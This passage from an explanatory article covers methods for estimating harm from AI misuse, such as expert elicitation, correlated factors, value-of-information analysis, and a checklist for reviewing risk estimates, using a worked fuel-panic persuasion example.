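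For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But some of the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated answers implied that current AI reduces expected harm. The model's explanation was that AI tools might hinder an attacker, but it had also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which excluded the rare large losses and so lowered the mean.

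The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modeling those disasters separately. Alternatively, researchers can ask experts for the whole distribution from the start. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of each level of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years.

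Another weakness is the assumption that the factors are independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 specialists and conclude that most current models make this assumption although it is "rarely justified". The six factors in the persuasion chain have 15 pairwise correlations and ten factors would have 45, so estimating them all soon becomes impractical. Analysts can instead link factors to a shared cause, such as the public's level of fear, or use *copulas*, mathematical functions that make variables move together without changing the range of each one. Both methods require further estimates, which may be no better than assuming independence.

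Jackson and colleagues also point out that nobody has been able to check models of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Most of the models are static and ignore how defenders respond, though officials in a fuel crisis might limit purchases within hours. The workshop's participants favored comparing several models built on different assumptions. If the models disagree about the total damage but agree that, say, extra fuel deliveries would reduce it more than a publicity campaign, officials can still use that result.

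SaferAI's researchers believe their method would also work for harmful manipulation, because it also has an actor, a series of steps and measurable harm. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, which have a standard catalog of attack steps. Jackson and colleagues note that manipulation has no equivalent catalog. The SaferAI researchers also don't claim their method works for diffuse risks that cascade over time. A fuel panic isn't diffuse, but much of its harm comes from people reacting to one another's actions, which a fixed series of steps represents poorly.

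In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a reader named Fabien questioned whether breaking the problem into steps helps. He suspected that experts would do better if asked directly for the total damage, because they would allow for feedback that the model leaves out. He also argued that if experts agree on each step but not on the total, modeling the steps only hides their disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. It would like to try both approaches and use one to check the other. This seems sensible for a crisis estimate, because a large gap between the two totals would suggest that the step-by-step model is missing something.

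Some checks on these estimates don't require waiting for a disaster. Murray and colleagues hope to record their predictions before other researchers run experiments on how much AI helps attackers. Assessors of persuasion could do the same for experiments with harmless acts, such as offering customers a real discount on electricity if they run their washing machines at night. If the experts can't predict how many customers will do so, there is little reason to trust their figures for a panic.

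### Choosing what to measure next

A study is most useful if its result could change a decision. To find the quantity most worth studying, an assessor can fix each one in turn at its low value and then at its high value, leave the others uncertain, and compare the expected harm. The table shows this comparison for the fuel example, assuming the factors are independent. Before any further research, the campaign's expected added harm is $1.2 million.

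| Quantity learned | Values tried | Expected added harm at each value |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers reached | 20% or 50% | $0.4 million or $2.4 million |
| Share who pay attention | 10% or 50% | $0.1 million or $3.5 million |
| Effect on attentive drivers | 2 or 10 points | $0.1 million or $3.5 million |
| Follow-on rate, R | 0.5 or 0.8 | $0.4 million or $2.4 million |
| Station capacity | 16% or 14% | $0.5 million or $2.7 million |

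Suppose officials could pay $3 million for emergency deliveries that would prevent any shortage. The campaign alone doesn't justify that cost on present knowledge. The cost would be justified if officials learned that half of the drivers reached would give the campaign their attention, or that the effect is 10 points. Finding out how many drivers the campaign reaches wouldn't change the decision, because expected harm stays below $3 million at both values for reach.

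In this example, attention and persuasive effect are equally valuable to know, but attention is easier to measure. Platforms already record how long people look at a post, whereas the assessor would still have to extrapolate the result of a new persuasion experiment to a crisis. Even a perfect measurement of the persuasive effect would narrow the range of extra drivers only from a factor of 3.7 in either direction to a factor of 2.8. Station capacity matters less than either, but it is a good place to start because a few phone calls to fuel distributors might establish it.

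Murray and colleagues recommend a similar analysis, and also suggest looking for the factor where expert disagreement most affects the result. In their cyberattack models, though, all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single study would have helped much. The ranking also depends on the assessor's starting ranges, so a factor may look unimportant only because its range was too narrow. This is a particular danger for R, because nobody has measured it in a crisis.

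### A checklist for someone else's estimate

A reader can begin by marking where each number came from. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses four grades for figures on harm and exposure: direct measurement, a combination of indirect measures, expert judgment, and no estimate. The fourth grade is useful because leaving a figure blank is less misleading than giving a number with no support. The reader can then ask the questions below about how the estimate uses its numbers. Each question comes with a change to the high case of the fuel example, where the multiplier was 3.3.

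1. What would the same attacker have done without AI? If human-written messages could have reached the same drivers and moved them by 7 points instead of 10, total harm without AI would be $25.5 million, and the multiplier would fall to 1.3.
2. On what scale did the estimate carry a laboratory effect over to the crisis? If the 10 points came from an experiment in which half of the control group acted, the same odds ratio gives only 5.6 points among drivers, 14% of whom refuel anyway. The multiplier would be 2.2.
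3. Where does R come from, and does it apply to everyone? Suppose the 4% of drivers who react to the news were estimated with an R of 0.5, while the campaign's effect was estimated with 0.8. Using 0.8 for both raises the reaction to the news to 10% and lowers the multiplier to 2.3.
4. Are the units right? The campaign adds 12.5 percentage points of demand. A reader who took this for a 12.5% increase in the original 14% would expect demand of 15.75% and a multiplier of 1.15. The same check applies to views counted as people and to money moved counted as money lost.
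5. Does the estimate give a range, and does it say whether the factors move together? The chance of a multiplier of 3.3 or more is 1 in 1,300 if they are independent and 1 in 20 if they rise and fall together.
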